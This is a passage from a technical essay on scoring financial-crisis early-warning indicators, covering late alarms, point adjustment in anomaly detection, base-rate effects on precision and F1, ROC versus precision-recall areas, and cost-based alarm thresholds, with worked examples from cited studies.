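Counting late alarms as hits makes sense for a user who mainly wants to know that a crisis has begun. A central bank deciding whether to offer emergency loans or let banks use up their buffers can benefit from confirmation on the second day of a panic that may last weeks. The rule is also reasonable when the delay is shorter than the uncertainty in the crisis dates. An alarm that comes a month late by one chronology may be early by another, since published chronologies often disagree by a year.

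Discarding late alarms but still counting the misses suits a user who would ignore an alarm about a crisis that is already in the headlines. The late alarm does this user no harm, but the user still had no warning before the crisis. The last row has no good use because it removes three failures from the record. An analyst can produce the same result by accident by deleting crisis days from the data, which removes both the alarms and the events.

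Credit ratings show how much the treatment of late alarms can matter. In *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart found almost no downgrades of the worst-hit countries in the 18 months before the Asian crisis. Standard & Poor's still rated Thailand's foreign-currency debt A with a stable outlook on 24 June 1997, eight days before the country abandoned the baht's fixed exchange rate. By October it had cut the rating to BBB. Accepting downgrades up to six months late would credit the agency with catching the crisis, while counting only advance warnings would give it a miss and a false alarm.

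### The warnings of September 2008

Peng and colleagues date the start of the 2008 crisis to 23 September, when the S&P 500 had lost more than 5% in two trading days. Their alarms for that index fall on these dates:

| Indicator | Date of alarm | Lead over 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest block average | 19 September | two trading days |
| Gap between block averages | 19 September | two trading days |
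| Highest block volatility | 23 September | none |
| Ratio of block volatilities | 23 September | none |
| Value at risk (crisis-level alarm) | readings on 19 and 23 September | two trading days claimed |

The paper concludes that value at risk can forecast a financial crisis two days in advance. But a crisis-level alarm requires two readings, and the two-day lead is the time between them. On 19 September only the first reading was available, and it had not even crossed the −5% line for an ordinary alarm. The second reading, which completes the alarm, came on the day of the crash. The paper's formulas also include each day's own return in that day's data window, so the second reading already uses the return from the day of the crash.

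On a more charitable reading, each date is the day a value applies to, not the day someone could have calculated it. The S&P 500's closing prices support this. The published volatility for 23 September is 3.97%, which is exactly the standard deviation of the eight two-day returns up to 19 September. Including the return up to 23 September gives 4.4%. If the value-at-risk readings follow the same convention, an investor could have calculated the alarm after the market closed on Friday 19 September, and the two-day lead is real. But then the volatility alarms, which Peng and colleagues describe as coming on the day of the crisis, also had a two-day lead, and the two alarms based on averages had a four-day lead. On either reading, value at risk gave no earlier warning than volatility, and the averages gave the earliest.

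The main trigger for the volatility alarm was a rise of 8.5% over 18 and 19 September, as news spread of an American plan to rescue the banks. It was the largest of the eight returns and accounts for almost two-thirds of the variance.

Whether an alarm counts as late also depends on the date chosen for the crash. All five alarms are late if the crash is dated to 15 September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Many people treat its failure as the start of the panic, and the S&P 500 fell 7.6% between 12 and 17 September. All five are early if the crash is dated to 29 September, when the index fell 8.8% in a day.

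The later crisis-level alarms are harder to defend. The German index triggered one on 26 March 2020, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a delayed impact on Germany. But the DAX had fallen by 12% on 12 March and reached its lowest close on 18 March, so the alarm came after the crash was over. The Chinese alarm came on 15 July 2015, after the market had fallen about 30% from its June peak. Peng and colleagues still count both as correct.

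Indicators that use recent returns tend to lag because a fall has to enter the data window before it can move the estimate. For example, the highest block volatility on the S&P 500 raises an alarm when the standard deviation of eight two-day returns exceeds 3%. If two-day moves have typically been 1.5% and the index then drops by 6% in two days, the standard deviation rises only to about 2.6%. A second 6% drop raises it to 3.1% and sets off the alarm, but by then the index is down by about 12%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their volatility signals appear only once a crisis has occurred, and they attribute the high miss rate to this.

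An indicator that lags can still score well, because large falls come in clusters. An alarm in response to the S&P 500's fall on 12 March 2020 would have been late for that fall but early for the one on 16 March. If every fall counts as a separate event, the indicator gets a miss and then a hit, and it can get many hits this way in a long crash. An analyst who wants to know whether the indicator anticipates crises should score only the first event of each episode.

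### Alarms during the recovery

Slow indicators can also keep giving alarms after a crisis begins. Credit may stay high relative to national income for years after banks fail because income has fallen. If an indicator gives an alarm in each of the 12 quarters before a crisis and the first 8 quarters after it starts, quarterly scoring gives 12 hits and 8 false alarms, so precision is 60%. Nobody would have acted on the last 8 alarms, since the crisis had already begun.

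Matthieu Bussière and Marcel Fratzscher described a more general version of this problem in 2006 and called it post-crisis bias. A model with only two categories, "crisis ahead" and "no crisis ahead", groups calm years with recovery years, when economies behave very differently. Bussière and Fratzscher proposed a model with three categories: calm, pre-crisis, and crisis or recovery.

Counting crisis and recovery quarters as "no crisis ahead" can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose a country has 72 calm quarters with credit growth of 5%, 12 pre-crisis quarters with 12%, and 16 quarters of crisis and recovery. The real difference between calm and pre-crisis quarters is 7 points. If credit shrinks by 3% a year during the crisis and recovery, the average for the "no crisis ahead" quarters drops to 3.5%, and the difference appears to be 8.5 points. If credit growth instead stays at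 12% for those 16 quarters, the average rises to 6.3% and the difference appears to be 5.7 points, even though the indicator is equally informative before a crisis in both cases.

Most researchers deal with this by leaving out the crisis and some of the recovery. Drehmann and Juselius, like Beltran and colleagues, ignore signals in the two years after a crisis begins, and argue that predicting another crisis at that point makes no sense. This rule, the third in the table above, also excludes late alarms, but a crisis still counts as a miss if no alarm preceded it. They note that banking crises last nearly three years on average, so even with the two-year gap some alarms are unfairly counted as false, which makes the noise-to-signal ratio look slightly too high.

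The two-year gap does little harm in their sample, because no country in it had two crises less than five years apart. Stock-market falls can come much closer together. A two-year gap after 23 September 2008 would delete the falls of that October and the low of March 2009. For a daily indicator, a gap of a few days or weeks is more suitable, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the scores.

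### Scoring by day and by event

A crisis indicator often stays on for many days, so the analyst also has to decide whether to count days or events. Suppose there are four crises, each with a 60-day warning window, and the alarm is on for 15 days of each window. The hit rate is 25% by day, since the alarm is on for 60 of the 240 days, but 100% by event, since it comes on before all four crises.

Now add one false alarm that lasts for 60 days in a quiet year.

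| | Counted by day | Counted by event |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 4 |
| False alarms | 60 | 1 |
| Misses | 180 | 0 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 25% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The daily hit rate understates the value of an indicator to a user who needs only one clear warning. But the event count treats a two-month false alarm as one mistake, the same as a one-day false alarm, even though a bank could have to hold extra capital for the whole two months. Persistence can also be valuable in itself. Drehmann and Juselius consider a steady signal better than one that keeps switching on and off, since policymakers tend to wait for confirmation.

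Two indicators can score almost the same on crisis days but very differently on crisis onsets. Wang and colleagues' study of the Chinese stock market compares a neural network that has a memory for past inputs with a simpler one, over a test period of 729 days that includes 207 crisis days and 6 crisis onsets. The network with memory correctly predicted 200 of the crisis days, and the simpler one 196. But the network with memory warned of 5 of the 6 onsets, on average 2.4 days ahead, while the simpler one warned of only 2. The simpler network was mostly good at recognising a crisis that had already started.

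The 96.6% that Wang and colleagues call accuracy in their summary is this daily hit rate, 200 out of 207 crisis days. Predicting a crisis tomorrow whenever there is one today would get 201 of those days right, or 97.1%, and miss only the onsets. The network shows some skill only on the onsets, of which there are just six.

### What anomaly detection found out the hard way

Engineers who monitor servers, spacecraft and water plants have the same problem. They want an alarm when readings become abnormal, and an abnormal spell usually lasts a while. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* lists predicting stock-market crashes among the uses of anomaly detection, and attributes the trouble with F1 to the mismatch between points in time and events.

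For several years the standard way to match alarms to abnormal spells was a rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any moment of an abnormal spell, the scorer treats every moment of the spell as correctly flagged, then calculates precision, hit rate and F1 by moment. The reasoning was that one alert is enough for an operator to step in. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises the hit rate from 20% to 79% and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same predictions.

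Point adjustment can turn one lucky guess into many correct detections. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gave each moment a random score and chose the best alarm threshold, as other researchers did for their own methods. With point adjustment, the random scores beat all seven published methods on four of five standard datasets. On data from a water-treatment plant, they had an F1 of 0.969, against 0.216 without adjustment. The exception was a dataset whose abnormal spells averaged 90 time steps, while those in the other datasets run to hundreds or thousands. A long spell gives a random detector more chances to hit it once, and each hit then gets more credit.

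Crisis warning windows are long too. Suppose an indicator raises alarms at random on 5% of 3,900 trading days, which include four 60-day windows. On average, 12 alarms fall inside the windows and 183 outside, so the daily F1 is 0.06. But the chance of at least one alarm in a 60-day window is 95%. Point adjustment therefore raises the 12 hits to about 229 and leaves the 183 false alarms unchanged, which gives an F1 of 0.70, a score that would look respectable among published crisis indicators.

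One fix, proposed by Kim and colleagues, is to count the whole spell as detected only if the detector flags more than a set percentage of it. An alarm that is on for 15 days of a 60-day spell would qualify at a 20% threshold but not at 50%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another version, which gives credit only if the alarm comes within the first few steps of the spell. When one warning during the spell is enough, the same survey recommends a composite F-score. This combines the hit rate by event with the precision by day, so a long false alarm lowers the score more than a short one. The random alarms above would have a composite F-score of only 0.12.

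*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives each abnormal spell its own hit rate between 0 and 1 and averages over the spells. Part of the credit is for detecting the spell at all, and the rest depends on how much of it the detector covers, which part, and in how many pieces. The user chooses the weights. If the alarm is on for 15 days of a 60-day warning window, the hit rate is 100% with full weight on detection, 25% with full weight on coverage, and 62.5% with equal weights.

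The position setting is the most useful one for crises. If the first day of the window has a weight of 60, the second 59, and so on down to 1, then 15 days of alarm at the start of the window score 43%, and 15 at the end score 7%. Tatbul and colleagues recommend this front-end bias where an early response is critical, as in detecting cancer. They suggest a bias towards the middle where reacting too early is also harmful, as when a self-driving car has to brake hard. Drehmann and Juselius's regulator, who wants a warning neither one quarter nor six years ahead, has a similar need. The user can also penalize an alarm that flickers. If the 15 days come in three separate spells, dividing the coverage score by three lowers it from 25% (with equal weights) to about 8%.

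This flexibility means that two researchers can choose different weights and get different scores for the same alarms. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, try to settle the matter by listing nine properties that a score should have, such as preferring a detector that catches an extra spell, raises fewer false alarms or gives its alarm earlier. None of the 37 existing scores they analysed has all nine, so they propose two new ones that do. However, they assume that the labels are correct, which is hard to accept for banking crises. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, sort more than 20 scores by purpose, such as rewarding early alarms or limiting the work of checking false ones, and advise choosing by task. They also find that point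 adjustment is among the scores that random guesses inflate most easily.

Newer scores are less likely to rate random alarms highly, but some still do when only the best of many attempts is kept. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacements for point adjustment on 250 series, counting a random detector as successful when it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, the random detector succeeded on at most 11% of the series under any replacement. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, it succeeded on 98% of the series under a score based on the distance in time between alarms and events, and on about 60% under scores based on the false positive rate. Under most scores based on precision and hit rate, it succeeded on less than 15%. Lyu recommends using these scores and disclosing the number of attempts. An economist who tries many window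 lengths and publishes the best one should likewise disclose how many were tried.

The most recent work examines the tolerance around each event, the closest equivalent in anomaly detection to a warning window. A widely used score, the volume under the surface, averages the trade-off between precision and hit rate over all alarm thresholds and a range of tolerances. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that a random detector's average score rises from 0.03 with no tolerance to 0.16 with tolerances of up to 128 time steps. Their alternative widens the tolerance around an event only when the detector gains more from it than random guessing would, which brings the random detector's average back down to 0.04. Crisis researchers can run a simpler check on any warning window by placing the same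 number of alarms on random dates and scoring them by the same rules.

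## What rarity does to precision and F1

Alarms are right more often when events are common, whether they are random or come from a good indicator. An indicator with the same skill on two records can have a precision of 15% on one and 81% on the other just because events are twenty times as common on the second.

The size of the effect follows from the four-cell table. Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate and f the false positive rate. Events make up a share b of all periods, and the indicator warns of a share H of them, so hits make up b × H of all periods. The other 1 − b are quiet, and the indicator raises an alarm in a share f of them, so false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is hits divided by all alarms:

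precision = b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × f)

F1 is hits divided by the average of alarms and events, which gives:

F1 = 2 × b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × f + b)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) gives equivalent formulas for precision and F1. The first can be checked against the value-at-risk indicator on the S&P 500, which had a base rate of 20 in 3,900, a hit rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 7 in 3,880. The formula gives a precision of 70.8%, the same as calculating it directly from the counts.

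The next table applies the formulas to an indicator that warns of 85% of events and raises an alarm in 5% of quiet periods. The counts are for 10,000 periods.

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Miss rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 495 | 15% | 15% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 500 | 425 | 475 | 15% | 47% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 450 | 15% | 65% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 400 | 15% | 81% | 0.83 |

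The first row has 9,900 quiet periods, and 5% of them produce false alarms. That makes 495 false alarms, or almost six for every hit. The last row has slightly fewer false alarms but twenty times as many hits.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds of an event multiplied by H / f, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 17 here. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of an event are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alarm is right are 17 to 99, a precision of about 15%. Crisis researchers often report the noise-to-signal ratio, which is f / H, but a reader also needs the base rate to work out the precision from it.

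Precision reaches one half only if false alarms don't outnumber hits, so the false positive rate f can be at most H × b / (1 − b). With a hit rate of 85% and a base rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.9%. On the S&P 500 record the limit is 0.44%, and the value-at-risk indicator's false positive rate was well below it, at 0.18%. On daily data with one event in a hundred days, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 12 false alarms a year against two or three events, although 5% would sound strict in many fields.

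### Comparing F1 across records

The miss rate is the same in every row of the table because its formula uses only events. Precision and F1 depend on both events and quiet periods, so they can't be used to compare indicators across markets, periods or label rules with different base rates. For example, the value-at-risk indicator had an F1 of 0.773 on the S&P 500, which had 20 events. With the same hit rate and false positive rate on a record with 52 events, as many as the Chinese CSI 300 had, its F1 would have been about 0.86.

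A longer warning window raises the base rate if every quarter inside it counts as an event. With a banking crisis every 20 years, a hit rate H of 85% and a false alarm rate f of 5%, precision would be 47% for a one-year window, 65% for two years and 85% for five. In practice H and f would also change with the window, usually for the worse, because the early quarters of a long window are harder to tell from calm ones. But an author who reports better precision with a longer window has to show that the improvement is larger than the higher base rate alone would produce.

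The formula holds H and f fixed, but they may change when the sample changes. The indicator in the first row has 85 hits and 495 false alarms in 10,000 days. Suppose we add another 10,000 days without a crisis. If these resemble the existing quiet days, the indicator raises 500 more false alarms and precision drops to 8%. If they are so calm that the indicator raises no alarms, precision stays at 15% and the false positive rate halves to 2.5%. A researcher can therefore lower the false positive rate by extending the sample through a calm period, even though the alarms are no more reliable.

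### Rebalanced test sets

Models trained on data with very few events tend to ignore the events, so researchers often balance the data first by discarding quiet cases or generating extra events. This can be a reasonable way to build an indicator, but scoring it on balanced data inflates its precision and F1. On a test set with equal numbers of events and quiet periods, the indicator above would have 85 hits for every 5 false alarms, giving it a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.89. At a real base rate of 1%, its precision is 15%.

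Blagus and Goeman, in *What (not) to expect when classifying rare events*, show why the balanced figure does not carry over. The hit rate and the false positive rate stay the same on the original data, but the ratio of alarms to events changes. They prove that when events are rare, an imperfect classifier cannot be equally accurate on events and quiet periods and also raise the same number of alarms as there are events. For example, at a base rate of 5%, an indicator that is right about 85% of events and 85% of quiet periods raises 1,850 alarms in 10,000 periods, which contain only 500 events.

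A reader can undo the rebalancing. If P is the precision on a half-and-half test set and b is the real base rate, then:

real precision = b × P / (b × P + (1 − b) × (1 − P))

With P at 94.4% and b at 1%, the corrected precision is 14.7%. When crises are rare, the correction needs an exact P, since a P of 94% gives 13.7% and a P of 95% gives 16.1%. If a paper gives only F1 and the hit rate, precision is F1 × H / (2 × H − F1). If events make up some share of the test set other than half, one can convert the reported precision to odds, divide by the odds of an event in the test set, and multiply by the odds of an event in the real world, which gives the real-world precision as odds. The correction fails if the researcher kept only the easiest or hardest quiet periods, because then f is wrong too.

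Rebalancing can also change which of two indicators looks better. We can compare the indicator used so far, the sensitive one, with a cautious one that warns of only 60% of events but raises an alarm in 1% of quiet periods.

| | Precision, half events | F1, half events | Precision, 1% events | F1, 1% events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (H = 85%, f = 5%) | 94% | 0.89 | 15% | 0.25 |
| Cautious (H = 60%, f = 1%) | 98% | 0.75 | 38% | 0.46 |

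The sensitive indicator has the higher F1 on the balanced test set, but the cautious one does whenever events make up less than about 8% of periods. For the same reason, the alarm threshold that gives the highest F1 shifts as crises become rarer. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found such disagreements in practice when comparing methods that predict new connections in a network. With one true connection for every ten false ones in the test set, a score that depends on the base rate often ranked the methods quite differently from one that does not. The study warns that conclusions from balanced test sets may be wrong.

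### What a score has to beat

On average, random alarms have a precision equal to the base rate b, however many there are. Their F1 is about 2 × b × q / (q + b), where q is the share of periods they cover, so it increases with q. The highest expected F1 without predictive information therefore comes from a permanent alarm and equals 2 × b / (1 + b). For base rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, this is 0.02, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.33.

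van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, generalise this idea. They take every classifier that labels a random share of cases as events, work out which share gives the best expected score, and use that score as the minimum for any real model. For most measures the best share turns out to be all or nothing, or very nearly so. For F1 it is a permanent alarm, while for accuracy with rare events it is no alarm at all, as Gilbert pointed out to Finley. They regard a model that scores below this baseline as a major warning sign.

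Baselines can be high in crisis research. In the test of neural networks on the Chinese stock market, 207 of 729 days were crisis days, so signalling a crisis every day would have given a baseline F1 of 0.44. An F1 of 0.45 would barely beat that baseline, but it would be far above the baseline of 0.01 on the daily S&P 500 record.

Dividing a score by its baseline does not make it comparable across records either. The sensitive indicator's F1 is more than twelve times the baseline at a base rate of 1%, but only two and a half times the baseline at 20%. A permanent alarm is also very easy to beat. A simple rule such as "crisis tomorrow if there is one today" is much harder to beat on daily labels, and so is a publicly available market series.

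### Measures that do not move with the base rate

The simplest measure that does not depend on rarity is the hit rate minus the false positive rate. Peirce proposed it in 1884. Meteorologists call it the Hanssen-Kuiper skill score, and other fields call it Youden's J or informedness. The sensitive indicator scores 85% − 5%, or 0.80, at every base rate in the table above. A perfect indicator scores 1. Random alarms score 0 on average, as do a permanent alarm and no alarm, so no separate baseline is necessary.

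Gresnigt, Kole and Franses used this score for stock-market crash warnings. Their model comes from the study of earthquakes, where each shock temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks. They fitted it to the S&P 500 from January 1957 to September 2008, which had 687 events in 13,738 trading days, or 5%. They then tested 16 versions from September 2008 to the start of 2013, defining events as moves beyond the 95%, 97% or 99% thresholds. All 16 had a significantly higher hit rate than false positive rate. GARCH models, a standard way of forecasting volatility, did slightly worse. Models of the time between events predicted too few events and scored around zero.

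The hit rate minus the false positive rate suits comparisons across levels of severity. If the three levels had base rates of 5%, 3% and 1%, the sensitive indicator would score 0.80 at each level. Its precision would be 47%, 34% and 15%, and a reader might conclude that it is worse at predicting severe crashes. But the score does not distinguish the first fall of a crash from later ones. Gresnigt and colleagues estimate that earlier events triggered 76% to 85% of the 687 events, so much of the skill may come from predicting that a crash will continue.

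Another weakness of this measure is that it gives one percentage point of false positive rate the same weight as one of hit rate, even when there are 99 quiet days for every event. It clearly favours the sensitive indicator, as the cautious one scores only 0.59. In 10,000 days with 100 events, the sensitive indicator catches 25 more events but raises 396 more false alarms, or 16 for each extra event. Many users, though not all, would reject that trade-off. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early oesophageal cancer, raises the same objection to balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of quiet cases classified correctly. A low false positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. The sensitive indicator has a balanced accuracy of 90%, even though 85% of its alarms are false at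 a 1% base rate.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between alarms and events, also has a baseline of zero for random alarms, and some researchers recommend it for rare events. But it changes with the base rate. The sensitive indicator scores 0.80 when events are 50% of periods, 0.79 when they are 20% and 0.34 when they are 1%.

### ROC curves against precision-recall curves

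All the scores so far describe an indicator at one alarm threshold. Researchers who don't want to choose a threshold often plot the indicator's performance at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate. The area under it is the probability that the indicator was higher in a random event period than in a random quiet one. Drehmann and Juselius use this measure for banking crises. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all the events. An uninformative indicator has a ROC area of 0.5 at any base rate and a precision-recall area equal to the base rate.

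For years the standard advice was to use precision-recall curves when events are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. One of their examples compares two sets of 20 cases. In the first, with 10 events, a classifier gets 6 hits and 4 false alarms. In the second, with 5 events, it gets 3 hits and 6 false alarms. Both results have a hit rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, so they share a point on a ROC plot, but precision falls from 60% to 33% and F1 from 0.60 to 0.43. They argued that readers of ROC plots misjudge how reliable a classifier will be in use. Beger (2016), in *Precision-Recall Curves*, made the same argument about forecasts of civil war, where a model with a high ROC area can still give many false alarms for each correct one.

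Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, accept that precision falls as events become rarer but reject the conclusion that the ROC curve is therefore misleading. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were events, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's ROC area stayed the same at every base rate, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. In a related simulation, the same point on a ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when one case in ten was an event and 0.39 when one in a hundred was. They argue that the ROC curve measures the classifier, while precision measures the classifier on a particular data set. They also tried subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area, dividing by it and rescaling. None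 of these removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier.

They also tested a version of the calm-decade problem, using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added quiet cases drawn at random from the existing ones, the ROC area didn't change and the precision-recall area fell. When they added copies of the easiest quiet case, the ROC area rose towards 1 and the precision-recall area didn't change. A long calm period in a crisis sample can therefore inflate the ROC area, so the complaint that ROC areas look too good on rare events is sometimes right.

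McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare the ROC and precision-recall areas by setting the alarm threshold at the indicator's reading for each event in turn. The ROC area is one minus the average false positive rate over these thresholds, and the precision-recall area is one minus the average false-alarm ratio. The false-alarm ratio divides by the number of alarms, which is small at high thresholds, so the precision-recall area gives much more weight to false alarms among the highest readings.

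Suppose a record has 100 days and 2 events, and the indicator's readings for the events rank 2nd and 50th. The ROC area is 0.75 and the precision-recall area is 0.27. Moving the higher-ranked event up to 1st raises the precision-recall area to 0.52, while moving the other event up to 49th barely changes it. Either improvement adds the same 0.005 to the ROC area.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare events are. They recommend the ROC area when missed events are the main concern, because the events at risk of being missed are those with low readings. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are the main concern and the user will act only on the highest readings. A finance ministry worried about an unforeseen banking crisis is in the first position, and a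 fund that pays to hedge at every alarm is closer to the second.

If one group in a sample has events much more often than another, choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve tends to favour improvements in the first group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, one procedure that chose models this way made the model worse for the low-rate group. The effect was mixed in real data sets where the two groups' rates were closer. A crisis model that pools emerging markets with rich countries, where crises have been rarer, could have the same problem.

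McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area is better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for detecting rare cases such as card fraud, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support its claim that the precision-recall area is more informative.

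Much of the dispute comes from two different uses of a score. Someone comparing indicators across countries or decades needs a measure that does not change with the base rate, and here the critics of precision-recall curves are right. In Li's 156 simulated data scenarios, the ROC area varied least of 18 measures as the base rate changed. But someone deciding whether to act on an alarm in one market faces that market's base rate, and Saito and Rehmsmeier were right that a ROC area does not give the chance that the alarm is correct. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) would keep the ROC area, the precision-recall area and F1, provided that readers interpret each against the share of events in the data. They also found that the ROC areas of random predictions vary a lot, and that a single lucky run can reach about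 0.75.

Richardson and colleagues propose a compromise, the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum acceptable false positive rate. Like the precision-recall area, it concentrates on high readings, but it doesn't change with the base rate. They use a limit of 10%, which is too loose for daily crisis warnings. At a base rate of 1%, it would allow 990 false alarms in 10,000 days, for at most 100 hits. They suggest changing the limit only by factors of ten, so 1% or 0.1% would be the natural choices.

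### A cryptocurrency risk index

In *ASRI*, Farzulla and Maksakov (2026) built a daily score from 0 to 100 for stress in cryptocurrency markets. It combines measures of liquidity, regulatory opacity, spillovers from conventional finance and the concentration of stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a fixed value). They tested it on four crises in 2022 and 2023, from the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and counted each of the 30 days before a crisis as an event. The record had 124 events in 1,402 days, a base rate of 8.8%.

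The ROC area of 0.866 makes the indicator look somewhat better than it is, and the precision-recall area of 0.298 makes it look somewhat worse, since that is more than three times the 0.088 that random readings would get. At the threshold that maximised the hit rate minus the false positive rate, the hit rate was 75.8%, precision was 35.2% and F1 was 0.481, against 0.16 for a permanent alarm. These figures imply about 94 hits and 173 false alarms, so the false positive rate was 13.5%. With the same hit rate and false positive rate, precision would be 85% if half the days in the test set were events and 5% if only one in a hundred were.

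In a longer sample of 1,841 days with 120 events, the base rate was 6.5% and precision at the same threshold fell to 32.5%. If the hit rate and false positive rate had stayed the same, the formula would have given a precision of 28%. Precision was presumably higher than that because the additional days were calmer than the rest.

The precision-recall area is low partly because, as McDermott and colleagues describe, it gives the most weight to the highest readings, and these were mostly less reliable than the moderately high ones. On the longer sample, 47 of the 156 days with readings of 50 or more (30%) fell within the 30 days before a crisis, compared with only 8 of the 46 days with readings of 60 or more (17%). Some of the 38 false alarms at 60 or more may be late alarms, since the index peaked around the crises and only days before a crisis count as events.

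Farzulla and Maksakov report that the VIX, a free, widely published index of expected volatility in the US stock market, did at least as well as their new index on the same days, with a ROC area of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of 0.354. They present their index as a tool for describing stress in hindsight, not as a proven early-warning system. They also emphasize that their results depend on only four crises, however many days the sample has. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Never Mind the Metrics* that a large test set does not make the estimate for a rare class certain.

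## Choosing the alarm threshold and weighing misses against false alarms

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more crises but also causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, which only the user can judge. The formulas for most common scores nevertheless include an implicit weighting of the two errors.

### The cost rule

Suppose a false alarm costs C and a miss costs M, while correct alarms and correct silence cost nothing. If the probability of a crisis is p, raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C on average, and staying silent costs p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

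p > C / (C + M)

The threshold depends only on w = M / C, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, and equals 1 / (1 + w). A user for whom a miss is as bad as four false alarms should act when the probability of a crisis exceeds 20%. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold drops to 1%.

The user pays for the precaution after a correct alarm too, but the rule still works. If the precaution costs A and avoids a loss of L, a false alarm wastes A, and a miss costs L − A more than a correct alarm would have. The probability threshold is then A / L. A fund that pays 0.5% of its value to hedge against a 5% loss should hedge when the probability of a crisis exceeds 10%.

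Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, compare choosing an alarm threshold to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. They also show that the best threshold does not depend on how the probabilities are distributed, because moving the threshold slightly affects only the periods whose probability lies right at it.

The rule does need calibrated probabilities, which means that events must occur in about one in ten of the periods given a 10% probability. An analyst can convert a reading such as a credit gap of 9 points into a probability by fitting a logit or probit model, two standard ways of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. This method fails when higher readings are not more reliable. In Farzulla and Maksakov's cryptocurrency index, the highest readings were less reliable than moderately high ones. A user with a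 w of 4 should in theory act on the moderately high readings and ignore the extreme ones, though few people would trust such a rule.

Peng and colleagues chose their thresholds without stating any costs. The lowest block average must fall below −1% to raise an alarm on the S&P 500 and below −3% on the Chinese index, and they concede that such choices are subjective. The threshold of their value-at-risk indicator is easier to interpret, at least roughly. The indicator uses a 5% risk level, so a reading worse than −5% means the model estimates a more than 5% chance of a fall larger than 5%. By the cost rule, this suits a user with a w of 19. But the model's probabilities can't be well calibrated. Under a normal distribution, even the reading of −8.4% on 23 September 2008 would imply only about a one-in-six chance of such a fall, yet 17 of the 24 alarms on the S&P 500 were right. Either the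 model greatly understates the danger or the study matched alarms to falls generously.

Once a user has chosen w, they can compare two records by counting a cost of w for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. On the S&P 500, the value-at-risk indicator had 3 misses and 7 false alarms, for a total cost of 3w + 7. The gap between block averages had no misses and 9 false alarms, for a total cost of 9. Value at risk is therefore the better indicator only if w is below two-thirds, which means that the precaution costs more than 60% of the loss it avoids.

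### What F1 assumes

F1 is the number of hits divided by the average of the number of alarms and the number of events. One more alarm, in a period with crisis probability p, adds p to the expected hits and one half to that average, so it raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1. Zachary Lipton, Charles Elkan and Balakrishnan Naryanaswamy proved more generally in 2014 that the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the indicator can reach.

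Setting F1 / 2 equal to 1 / (1 + w) gives w = 2 / F1 − 1, the weight that F1 puts on a miss.

| Best F1 | Best threshold | False alarms that one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 19 |

An indicator with 10 hits, 10 false alarms and 10 misses has an F1 of 0.5. If a lower threshold catches one more crisis and adds three false alarms, the counts become 11, 13 and 9, and F1 is still 0.5. One extra hit therefore has the same weight as three extra false alarms. This weight of three equals one divided by F-star, since F-star is one-third here.

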